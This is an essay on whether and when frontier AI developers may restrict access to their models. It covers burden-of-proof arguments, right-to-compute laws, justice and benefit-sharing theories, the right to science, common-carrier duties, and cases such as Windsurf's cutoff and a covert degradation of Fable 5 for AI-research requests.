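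Many of the less burdensome measures leave the model alone. Banks can block suspicious payments, security firms can fix vulnerable software, and companies that sell fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers. Brooks would also accept a duty on developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government institutions and document why they decided to release. Brooks does accept restrictions on technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use, and cites export controls on software for breaking into computers as an example of a targeted rule.

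In the article, Brooks mainly demands evidence, and treats risk as depending on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. The burden of proof can decide whether a model is restricted. Suppose that restricting a model for a year would cost its users $100 million in lost benefits, but might prevent an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. Regulators who simply compared costs would restrict the model whenever the probability of the attack exceeded 10%. A presumption of access might require the expected damage to be at least twice the cost, which raises the threshold to 20%. The presumption would therefore change the decision only when the estimated probability was between 10% and 20%. Brooks would also give a 15% estimate based on experiments more weight than a guess of 15%.

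Brooks argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict access, because society would not accept limits on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without specific and compelling evidence of harm. But this list leaves out medicines, which a company must show to be safe and effective before selling them, and even groceries contain additives that needed approval. A better reason is that frontier models are so general. Researchers can test a medicine for the one disease it treats, but nobody could list in advance what millions of people would do with a frontier model. If developers had to prove the benefits first, most of the benefits would never appear in the evidence. But the same generality means that nobody can list all the harms in advance either.

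Brooks also believed in August 2025, before Mythos, that the best models of the time gave malicious users only negligible advantages. Someone who fully accepts Brooks's method could reach a different conclusion today, at least about cyberattacks. Brooks grants that keeping models closed measurably lowers risk in several categories, so the disagreement is about whether that reduction justifies keeping them closed.

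A different objection concerns who sets the default. Seger and colleagues point out in *Democratising AI* (2023) that "democratising" AI can mean letting more people use it or giving the public more say over it, and that these aims can conflict. If most people want access to certain systems restricted, giving the public more say means restricting access. Advocates of the presumption can reply that a majority must still justify the restriction to the people it affects, as it must when it limits speech. But they cannot present open access as the democratic option regardless of what the public wants.

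### Right-to-compute laws

Montana has put a version of the presumption into law. Its governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Act requires government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, strict scrutiny, to laws that limit fundamental rights. The Act derives its right from the state constitution's protections for property and free expression.

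A compelling interest is one "of the highest order" in protecting the public, which the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act's examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. The list is open, and attacks with biological weapons would surely qualify too. Necessity means that the government has to show that the restriction is needed, and narrow tailoring means that it must not restrict much beyond its target. If a state wanted to stop chatbots from swindling old people, a ban on deceptive sales would probably pass the test, but a ban on chatbots for everyone over 70 would not.

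The Act also shows how safety rules work under the presumption. An organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, does not need prior approval and has to write a risk management policy only after it has deployed the system.

Despite its strong wording, the Act would not have affected either of the best-known restrictions of 2026. It applies only to state and local government, so Anthropic could withhold Mythos from anyone in Montana. It does not override federal law, so the export-control order applied there too. It also preserves trade secrets, so a developer can still keep its weights private.

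Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) counted similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia in May 2026, when only Montana's had become law. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, offers a model bill nearly identical to Montana's law, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the institute, says he has argued for the broad idea for 34 years.

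New Hampshire's bill came closest to becoming law. A House committee backed it by 15 votes to 0 and the House passed it on 11 March, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. Ohio's bill has had at least four committee hearings, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market institute that wants Michigan to pass a similar bill. It quotes Barkley's defence of the Ohio bill: "The government must justify restrictions, not the other way around."

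Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that restrict local governments, told Route Fifty that there is no absolute right to do anything. Zellers compared limits on AI to bans on smoking indoors, and said that protecting children and protecting older people from scams were legitimate reasons for them. This is a good objection to an absolute right, but Montana's law does not create one. The real disagreement is over whether a limit needs a compelling purpose, as Montana's law requires, or only a legitimate one, as Zellers would accept.

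### Where the strong claim fails

Suppose a provider has spare capacity, and a user writes that he intends to poison a town's water supply and asks which chemical would work best. The strong claim, that only a shortage of capacity can justify a refusal, implies that the provider must answer. Almost nobody believes that. If the provider may refuse him despite having the capacity to answer, the strong claim is false.

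Defenders of default access could say that such cases are rare, or that the answer is in a textbook anyway. Both may be true, but they are only reasons to think the harm is small, so anyone who relies on them already accepts that a large enough harm would count against access. Others might prefer to punish the poisoner afterwards, as the law does with people who misuse cars. That works for harms that the threat of prison can deter and that courts can put right, but a court can't undo the poisoning of a town.

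dmtea has a better reply, which is that nobody can be trusted with the power to exclude. Even people with good intentions will give in to pressure, threats and deception, and end up cutting off legitimate users. So it might be wiser to have a rule that allows no exclusions at all, even though some of them would be justified, than to let a company choose. This is a serious argument for minor harms, where a provider's errors and abuses could easily cost more than the misuse it prevents. For the worst harms it is hard to believe, because a system that can exclude nobody must also serve the poisoner. Limits on the power, such as published criteria and a right of appeal, would address the same fear at a lower cost.

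The weaker claim allows the provider to turn the poisoner away, since the provider can say exactly why it did so. But the reason must cover everything the restriction covers. A danger in virology does not justify refusing help with a tax return, and a danger that ends when engineers have fixed a piece of software does not justify withholding a model after that. The risk from anonymous strangers is also no reason to refuse a hospital that has proved its identity, unless the provider has grounds to doubt the hospital's security.

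Much still depends on how demanding "sufficient" is. By Zellers's standard, Anthropic's deliberately broad biology filter on Fable 5 would be acceptable, since preventing biological attacks is plainly a legitimate purpose. If Montana's state government had imposed the same filter, it would have had to show that no narrower filter would be enough, and to keep showing this as the classifiers improved.

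## Arguments from equality and from a right to share in science

The presumption of access means that no one may shut people out of a model without a good reason. It does little for someone who is free to use the model but can't pay for it. Some people go further and argue that society owes people access, or at least a share of what AI produces, so somebody has a duty to provide it.

### AI as a primary good

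The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. They would not know their own aims either, so they could not ask for things that serve only particular aims, such as violins or cathedrals. But they would want what Rawls called primary goods, which are useful whatever one's aims, such as income, wealth and the social conditions that let people respect themselves.

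*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) sets out the principles that Rawls thought people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Everyone has the same basic liberties. People of similar ability have roughly equal prospects, whatever family they were born into. Any remaining inequalities in primary goods must be to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. This last rule, the difference principle, lets a surgeon earn more than a cleaner if the higher pay attracts enough good surgeons to make cleaners better off too.

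Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Agentic Inequality* that AI agents, which carry out long tasks for their users with little supervision, may become something like a primary good. A woman who wants to open a nightclub and a neighbour who wants to stop her could both use an agent to deal with the council. If agents help with almost any aim, their distribution becomes a question of justice, as the distribution of income already is.

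One could object that money is already a primary good, and that people with a fair income can buy an agent. That seems right as long as agents are for sale, so Rawls's idea gives a more distinctive objection to refusing customers than to charging them high prices. But the difference principle allows unequal access that helps the worst-off. If a head start for 50 defenders made the software in public hospitals safer, the poorest patients may have gained more from it than they would have from a release to everyone on the same day.

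### When agents widen gaps and when they narrow them

Sharp and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of inequality. Availability is whether a person has an AI agent at all. Quality covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliable it is, which tools and databases it can use, and how it tends to behave. Behavior matters because a pushy agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Quantity is how many agents someone can run. A tenant with one slow agent and a property company with a thousand fast ones both have access to AI, but the company can contest every tenant's complaint at once. Advantages in these dimensions add to each other, and a skilled user gets more out of the same agent than an unskilled one.

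Restrictions can affect availability, quality and quantity separately. Anthropic limited availability when it first released Mythos. The classifiers on Fable lower quality in a few subjects, and a monthly usage cap limits quantity.

Agents tend to widen inequality when they compete directly. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which more capable agents consistently got better deals from weaker ones. Large firms can also use their own data to improve their agents, which attracts more customers and brings in more data. Agents reduce inequality when they give people help they previously lacked, such as filling in benefit forms, comparing prices or coaching someone for a better job. Cheap agents may be good enough for many tasks, in which case the best ones add little.

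The evidence on work is mixed. Several studies found that AI tools helped inexperienced workers most, but the workers in those studies used AI as an assistant. Sharp and colleagues doubt that inexperienced workers will still benefit most if agents do whole jobs by themselves.

They propose research on "universal basic agency", a minimum of AI help for every citizen, which the state could supply itself or subsidise. They also note that societies tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers, and they leave open whether agents call for a stricter standard. One reason to think they do is that a brilliant lawyer can only take so many cases, while a company can run as many copies of an agent as it can pay for. Many societies do, however, provide a free lawyer to people accused of serious crimes, which is a precedent for guaranteeing a minimum where the stakes are high.

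### Five arguments for shared benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. It introduces them with two cases. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and they kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other carmakers use it without paying. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models.

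One argument starts from the human rights to food, health, education and shelter. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure one of these, people who lack it have a claim to it. One objection is that states, not engineers, owe people these things. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when states fail, the duty passes to those able to help. They accept that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met, and that most people do not yet need AI to enjoy their rights. If a rural clinic can diagnose its patients well with a two-year-old model, this argument gives it no claim to the newest one.

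The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. If people can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it, and developers could do enormous good by spreading the benefits of AI. Critics can answer that building a frontier model is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains. This reply is too quick, because most people accept a duty to help with little sacrifice partly because it is so undemanding. A duty that costs a company $10 billion is demanding, even if everyone else gains $1 trillion. The same duty can also count against access, because a release that does more harm than good is not beneficent.

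A third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses a birthplace. If it is unfair that some people are worse off through no fault of their own, those with better luck have a duty to reduce the unfairness. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing technology, not simply sending money, because technology is an especially powerful way to change people's prospects and the necessary transfers of money are not happening. Some philosophers in the tradition of Robert Nozick accept that the circumstances of birth are a matter of luck but deny that this creates a duty for anyone who did not cause the harm. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have little reply to them beyond insisting that fairness matters and turning to their other arguments.

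The argument from the "global tree of knowledge" holds that those who profit from a common effort should give something back to it. AI developers draw on more than the training data that Verma wrote about. They also depend on centuries of mathematics, on public schools and power grids, and on the miners who dig up metals for chips. Nozick held that people need not pay for benefits that simply come their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies gather knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, rather than receiving it passively.

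A harder objection is that some people, such as small children and people on remote islands, have contributed almost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody could trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. That is a sensible way to meet an obligation to unknown contributors, but it does not show that developers owe something to each islander. They also allow an exception for dual-use technology, under which a developer may withhold dangerous knowledge and compensate the public in another way, for example with a safer service built on it.

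The last argument is about the world economy. People everywhere live under trade and property rules that they did not choose and cannot escape, and many of these rules favour rich countries. Those who profit from an unjust system and have the power to improve it share a duty to do so. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly agree with the objection that this is a job for wealthy governments, which could reform trade or give more aid, but they think the duty spreads to other powerful actors when governments neglect it.

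Several of these replies depend on governments failing to act. If states taxed AI companies heavily and spent the money well on the poor, people would already have received much of what the companies owe them under these arguments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could accept this. They reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits, and they allow developers a larger return than other people. They call their conclusion "mechanism agnostic", meaning that free access, ordinary sales, public services or payments could all satisfy it.

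### The right to science

One version of the claim to share in technology is already part of international law. Article 15 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The article also protects authors' interests in their scientific work. The treaty has been joined by 169 countries, according to *Should we try to patent the sun?* (Hung, Mackenzie and Katrak, 2026). It does not bind the United States, which signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and whose government has the most influence over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

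The treaty places its duties on states, and lets them achieve the full right gradually, using as much of their resources as they can. A Kenyan who cannot get Mythos therefore has no direct claim against Anthropic under the treaty. But the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), the main guide to interpreting the right, says that states must stop private organisations from interfering with it. States should also ensure equal access to the applications of science, above all those that people need to enjoy other rights. In health, the standard is the best available applications, which might well come to include a frontier model if it diagnosed patients much better than older ones.

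Under Article 4 of the Covenant, states may limit the right. A limit must have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right, and serve only "the general welfare in a democratic society". The committee adds that it must be proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. If several measures would achieve the aim, the state must choose the one that restricts people's rights least.

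Suppose a state fears that people will use AI to design viruses. It could ban frontier models, block all requests about virology, or block those requests except from scientists who pass a check. If the last option would prevent as much misuse as the others, the state has to choose it. If too many impostors would pass the check, the state could justify blocking everyone's virology requests, but it could hardly justify banning frontier models. Article 4 does not include national security among its grounds for limiting rights, although the Covenant allows it as a ground for limiting trade union rights, so a state that restricts AI for security reasons would have to show that the restriction serves the general welfare.

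This is close to the presumption of access, but it adds a duty to provide access. Hung and colleagues want access to be the default, with justified exceptions, and say that the right does not require sharing every dangerous dual-use technology with everyone. They are also wary of private control because, by one estimate, genes that a company held as intellectual property led to up to a third less follow-on research than genes in the public domain.

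Yu (2025), writing in the Boston University Law Review, doubts that the right to science can settle hard cases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, India and South Africa proposed suspending more than thirty provisions of the world trade agreement on intellectual property so that more countries could make vaccines. Supporters could appeal to the right because people needed the existing vaccines, but so could opponents, because strong patents might encourage companies to develop vaccines for new variants and other diseases. Yu thinks the answer depends on how many lives are at stake and whether there are other good ways to pay for research.

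AI companies face a similar choice between serving today's users and training the next model. The right to science makes both aims more important but does not determine which should come first. It is more useful against restrictions that serve neither aim, such as withholding a safe, finished model so that an older one sells for longer.

### AI as a civil right

Crowcroft and colleagues propose a new right, called an Intergenerational Civil Right, that would guarantee fair access to AI for people alive now and limit AI's energy use to protect future generations. They point out that the EU's AI Act sets duties for companies but gives citizens no right to use AI, and that UNESCO's call for equitable access is not binding. Because of the energy limit, each person would have a right only to a fair share of a limited supply.

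Some supporters of these arguments compare AI to public libraries and argue that knowledge eventually belongs to the public, since patents and copyrights expire. The comparison shows at most that AI companies owe the public access eventually, which is less than these supporters want. A patent usually lets an inventor exclude others for 20 years, so a restriction that ends after four months would be very mild by that standard.

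Crowcroft and colleagues also worry about merit. Someone who pays for the best AI can "borrow" skills that other people spent years acquiring, and overtake them. This is a loss for a translator or an accountant who trained for a decade. Giving everyone the same AI would fix the unfairness between those who can pay and those who cannot, but it would not restore the value of that training, and might reduce it further, because every competitor could then borrow the skills.

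They conclude that selective restriction lacks moral justification. Their reasons are mostly about money, privilege and language, so these reasons count against a system in which only rich people get good answers, but they don't show that a hospital and a known fraudster must have the same access. Yu's warning also applies here, since declaring new rights without international consensus could weaken the protection of human rights in general.

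In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) argues for guaranteed access to AI in the United States. A "tokenocracy" would be a country in which justice, opportunity and political influence go to those with the largest AI budgets. Frazier cites a Washington Post report that richer areas use AI more, and Microsoft's estimate that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents. He says that in court, landlords hire lawyers and tenants do not, and that having a lawyer makes a tenant 35 percentage points less likely to be removed. In a study by the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, law professors compared answers to complex legal questions and preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time.

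These figures make the worry plausible, but they don't show how many more tenants would keep their homes if they had a better model. The 35 points measure the effect of human lawyers, who can appear in court and negotiate with the other side. Nyarko measured which answers professors preferred, not who wins a case. The figure for large companies would show a divide only if compared with a similar figure for small firms.

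Frazier proposes a "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of tokens that the government would give every American to spend with any certified provider. The government might fund it with a charge on the largest developers. He prefers this to Sam Altman's idea of giving each citizen a slice of one company's model because people could choose their provider. He also prefers it to Mark Zuckerberg's auction because an auction would not guarantee people access.

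The cost of the allowance depends heavily on which model it covers. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a million tokens of input and a million of output cost $48. Giving that to 340 million people every month would cost about $196 billion a year. With a model at a tenth of the price, it would cost about $20 billion. Bulk discounts would lower both figures, and many people would not use their full allowance. Still, a country could guarantee everyone a decent model much more easily than the best one. The allowance would also leave chosen restrictions in place.

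### Equal access, enough access, or a share of the benefits

These arguments might support three conclusions. The first is that everyone should have equal access, with the same models on the same terms. The second, which philosophers call a sufficientarian view, is that everyone should have enough access, with a model good enough for a decent life, even if other people have better ones. The third is that everyone should have a share of the benefits of AI, perhaps without ever using it themselves.

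Suppose a developer keeps a model to itself, uses it to discover a malaria drug, and gives the drug away. A villager who takes the drug has shared in the benefits. If she also has a free chatbot that can explain her children's homework and help her apply for a loan, she may have enough access too. But she does not have equal access, because the developer still has a model she cannot use.

Most of the arguments do not require equal access. Arguments from basic needs support giving people enough access, or just the food and medicine that AI helps produce. Beneficence favours whatever does the most good, which for the villager may well be the drug. The argument from luck supports making people's lives more equal, and equal access to models is only one possible means. Frazier's floor guarantees a minimum and lets richer people buy more. Crowcroft and colleagues come closest to demanding equality,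 though some of the allocation rules they consider give people unequal shares.

A share of the benefits is also the easiest of the three to combine with restrictions. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) discusses redistributing economic gains and transferring technology alongside preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A developer could withhold a model's virology abilities from nearly everyone and still have a duty to provide the world with cheap vaccines.

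But people who receive the benefits of AI without access to it depend on someone else to decide which benefits they get. The villager might have wanted help with her failing crops more than a malaria drug. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reads the right to science as including a right to take part in science, so handing out the products of science would not be enough. This is a good reason to prefer access where it is safe, but it is less persuasive for the few dangerous capabilities that hardly anyone needs to use personally.

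### Job applicants, patients and litigants

Whether people need only adequate access, or access equal to other people's, depends on what they use the model for. Suppose Ana and Ben apply for the same job, and the employer marks their applications out of 100. Without AI, each would get 70. Ana uses a frontier model, which adds 15 points, and Ben uses last year's, which adds 10, so Ana gets the job by 85 to 80. A year later they compete again. Ben now has the model Ana used before and scores 85, the same score that won last time, but he loses again because Ana has a newer model and scores 90.

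Now suppose they have the same infection. The newest drug cures 95% of patients and last year's cures 90%. Ben's chance of recovery is 90% whichever drug Ana takes. When he gets the newer drug a year later, his chance rises to 95%, even if Ana has something better by then.

Economists call a good positional when its value to one person depends on how much of it others have. Ben's model is largely positional when he competes for the job, but his medicine is not. A guaranteed minimum that improves every year will keep making him healthier but may never get him the job, so equality matters much more in the competition for the job than it does for his health.

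This does not show that Ben has a right to the frontier model, because the employer could make the contest fair either by giving him the same model as Ana or by asking both of them to write their applications without AI. Either way, they would compete on equal terms for the one job. Taking away Ana's medicine, by contrast, would not help Ben. Equality in a contest can therefore be a reason to restrict a model as well as to share it. A developer that keeps a new model from every applicant does not make the contest between them unfair.

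Litigation is partly a contest and partly a service that people need. Suppose a landlord gives a tenant 10 days' notice where the law requires 30. Last year's model can find that rule as well as the newest one can, so a tenant with the older model can win whatever the landlord is using. If the case turns on an obscure precedent, or the two sides' agents are negotiating a settlement, the result may depend on who has the better model. But courts are also supposed to reach the right answer, and better arguments on both sides can help them do so. That is a reason to prefer giving the tenant a better model over taking the landlord's away.

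These examples count more strongly against some restrictions than others. A job applicant with Fable 5.2 is hardly behind one with Mythos 5.2, because Mythos's advantages are in the guarded subjects. An applicant who can only afford a weak free chatbot may be far behind both. The first release of Mythos created a gap between the selected organisations and their competitors. The competitors lost little if the organisations used it only to repair their software. But if the organisations also used it to win contracts, a promise to share the benefits later would not have recovered the contracts their competitors lost.

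## The developer's freedom to refuse customers

A developer could answer all of these arguments by saying that it built the model and doesn't have to sell it. Nobody expects a novelist to explain why she chooses not to publish a finished book. If a company has the same freedom, it doesn't need a safety argument, or any other, to withhold a model.

### Ownership and freedom of contract

1. Whoever makes something without violating anyone's rights owns it.
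2. Owners may decide whether to sell, to whom and on what terms.
3. A person whom the owner turns away still has everything they had before, so the refusal does them no wrong.
4. The developer made its model without violating anyone's rights.
5. So the developer may turn anyone away without giving a reason.

Writers whose work went into the training data may say that the developer did violate their rights. Even if they are wrong, the argument is harder to apply to existing customers. When Anthropic declines to sell, a firm that has spent a year fitting its product around Claude can lose a great deal, while one that has never used Claude loses nothing.

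On grounds of liberty, people have a stronger objection to a government that forbids access than to a company that refuses to sell. A design studio turned away by OpenAI can try Anthropic or Google, but a legal ban would stop it from lawfully buying from any of them and would also restrict the freedom of companies that wanted to sell. Forcing OpenAI to serve the studio would restrict OpenAI's freedom, so someone who objects to interference has a reason to oppose both the ban and the forced sale.

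The freedom to refuse customers can protect the public as well as shareholders. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to Claude because it objected to language that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic could not have refused if it had been required to serve every customer on the customer's terms.

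But a firm's refusal becomes more like a state's ban when every firm has the same rule. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to create competing AI systems, and says this is standard across the industry. If so, every big provider will refuse a start-up that wants help from a leading closed model to build its own, much as if a law forbade it. The start-up can still use open models, unless the government restricts those too.

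### Innkeepers, railways and telephone companies

Some businesses lost the freedom to choose their customers long ago. English courts have required innkeepers to serve customers since at least the fourteenth century, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), which proposes similar rules for AI. A traveller who arrived after dark might have had nowhere else to sleep. American law later imposed comparable duties on railways and telephone companies.

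In law, a common carrier is a business that must carry anyone's goods or messages. It can charge more for faster service, but it has to treat customers in similar situations alike. For example, a railway may charge more for ten wagons of coal than for one, but it may not charge a mine double because the railway's owner has shares in the mine next door.

The usual grounds for such a duty are that the business has market power, that its customers depend on it, and that people can hardly do without what it sells. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose a version for AI that outsiders could test. The duty would apply only if switching models would require substantial re-engineering or make customers' products measurably worse, the provider also competes with those customers, and it can disadvantage them by means other than price, such as slower answers or missing features.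 A provider can easily blame either of these on safety or a lack of capacity.

An auditor could look for this by timing similar requests from the provider's own product and from a rival's, in the same region and on the same service tier. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating gaps of more than about 15% that last a week and have no documented reason. For example, if the slowest 1% of requests from the provider's own coding tool take at least 2 seconds, and the slowest 1% from a rival's take at least 2.4 seconds, the gap is 20%. Some of that gap might be innocent, since the provider's own product may run closer to the model's servers.

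### Windsurf and the question of dependence

AI companies compete with their customers. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to makers of coding tools and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. It is less clear how much those customers depend on Claude.

The best-known case is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant used a version of Claude by default. By April 2025 it had annual revenue of about $100 million. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end direct access to Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson mentioned "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*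 (2025) reports that Kaplan also cited limited computing power, but that the takeover was the main reason. The restriction was therefore mostly a choice, because OpenAI would still have been a rival if Anthropic had had more computing power.

Windsurf did depend on Anthropic's models, since frustrated users left for other tools. But the product survived and later offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic had cut Windsurf off over a purchase that OpenAI never completed.

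In January 2026 Anthropic went further and limited xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. xAI was Cursor's customer, and a supplier has more power over a market when it chooses its customers' customers as well as its own.

### Whether AI companies have a monopoly

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) compare AI models to railways and telephone networks in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. They want a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality of service. Nine out of ten companies in one recent intake of the start-up incubator Y Combinator were built around AI, and nearly all depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those three received 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite.

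Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) would apply several tools of utility law to AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to them in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to answer its users' requests, and more than $10 billion in revenue. If two companies each trained such a model and split the users evenly, together they would spend $7 billion, against $6 billion for one company. One firm is still cheaper, but $10 billion in revenue is enough to cover both firms' costs, so the cost of training does not keep a competitor out.

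They also point to companies that follow close behind the leaders. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model the next year for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. User data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so popularity alone does not put a model further ahead. The price of OpenAI's best model also fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens over about eight months in 2025. The price drop is weaker evidence now, since Fable 5 cost $10 a year later.

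Ramzanali and Rajan answer the point about followers by describing a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for only a few months but can do lasting damage in that time. Such damage is plausible for a start-up with four months of cash left, but less so for a hospital, which can use a slightly older model while it waits.

Goldstein and Salib disagree with Ramzanali and Wheeler less than the titles of their papers suggest. Goldstein and Salib mostly oppose controls on price and quality. In a footnote, they exclude companies that own several layers of the industry from their argument, and this kind of ownership is exactly what Ramzanali and Wheeler complain about. Even in a market with four fierce competitors, one of them can cut off a coding tool because it sells a competing one. Competition limits the harm, since the tool's maker can buy access elsewhere, but doesn't eliminate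 it.

The evidence seems too thin to require Anthropic or OpenAI to supply everyone, as a power company must. It does support a narrower duty to customers who have already built on a model. The developer would have to give them reasonable notice, treat similar customers alike and publish its grounds for refusing service. For a new customer with good alternatives, an ordinary commercial reason is probably enough to overcome the presumption of access.

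The law Ramzanali and Rajan propose would go further. It would cover which versions of a model customers can get and count the provider's own subsidiaries as customers, so a developer could not reserve a better version for its own coding tool without a good reason. Providers could still refuse fraudsters, companies controlled by foreign adversaries, and people who threaten security. Anthropic could probably keep vetting organisations for Mythos if it applied the same criteria to a rival's security team as to a partner's. No such law exists yet. The European Commission recently decided not to extend its rules for dominant digital platforms to generative AI, and Besanson and Celani note that the US Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision limits how far antitrust law can force companies to deal with others.

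### Too valuable to sell

A developer might withhold its best model simply to make more money. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the most profitable strategy depends on a company's lead over its competitors. A company with a long lead should sell access at a high markup. If several companies are level, the profit is in the products they build on their models. A company with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model for its own products, which customers with older models can't match.

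Suppose a developer can earn $100 million by selling a model to makers of accounting software and $150 million from its own accounting product, for a total of $250 million. If it keeps the model to itself and the other software makers have nothing as good, its own product earns $300 million, so withholding is more profitable. But if they can buy an equally good model elsewhere, its product still earns only $150 million, and it loses the $100 million in sales. This kind of withholding is profitable only when customers lack a substitute, which is also when the argument that the developer has a duty to serve them is strongest.

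Big Technology says the scenario may be unlikely, because it would probably destroy the companies' API income just as they prepare to go public. Altman has disavowed it, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands". Goldstein and Salib's argument about innovation partly defends withholding, since a few months of exclusive use might, like a patent, reward a company for an expensive and risky investment. But a company that keeps its model private does not publish its invention, as a patent holder must.

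### Customers who build rival models

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective at helping with some requests about building frontier models. Anthropic did not tell users when this was happening, and disclosed the practice only in the 319-page system card. It expected about 0.03% of traffic to be affected, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the affected requests came mostly from the few organisations that do this work.

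The company gave several reasons. It worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own, Interconnects reports. It added in the system card that using Claude to develop competing models already broke the terms of service, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). After the protests began, a spokesperson also mentioned preserving the lead in chips that the United States and its allies hold over their adversaries.

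According to Fortune (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the view that safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard proposed reversing Anthropic's rule, so that the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else would have access. His proposal is a useful test of motive, because if the danger is that AI advances too fast, Anthropic's own use of its models adds to that danger. Anthropic can reply that it takes more care than others do. That may be true, but the company is then comparing its own safeguards with those of its competitors, and it has a financial interest in finding its own better.

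Freedom of contract doesn't justify the secrecy, because buyers can only agree to terms they know about. These customers were paying full price for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. Within days the company apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, sees the episode as a sign of concentrated power, because a company could treat users this way and still lead the market. Another explanation for its continued lead is that 99.97% of the traffic was unaffected, so most customers had no reason to leave.

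Limits on distillation have a better commercial defence. If a rival can copy most of a $1 billion model for $50 million by collecting its answers, fewer companies will spend the billion. A ban on distillation also leaves customers free to use the answers for nearly everything else. The defence weakens when companies ask the state for help. Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the US trade representative regards Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property, and that advocates of open models fear restrictions even on models that developers built independently. Unlike a contract, which binds only the customers who accept it, a ban on those models would bind people who never used Claude or ChatGPT.

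### Fear as advertising

In April 2026 Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. The accusation is commercially plausible, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound very good, and organisations that are not on the access list will want to join it. Anthropic was also about to file for its share sale, so a reputation for having the strongest model was worth a lot.

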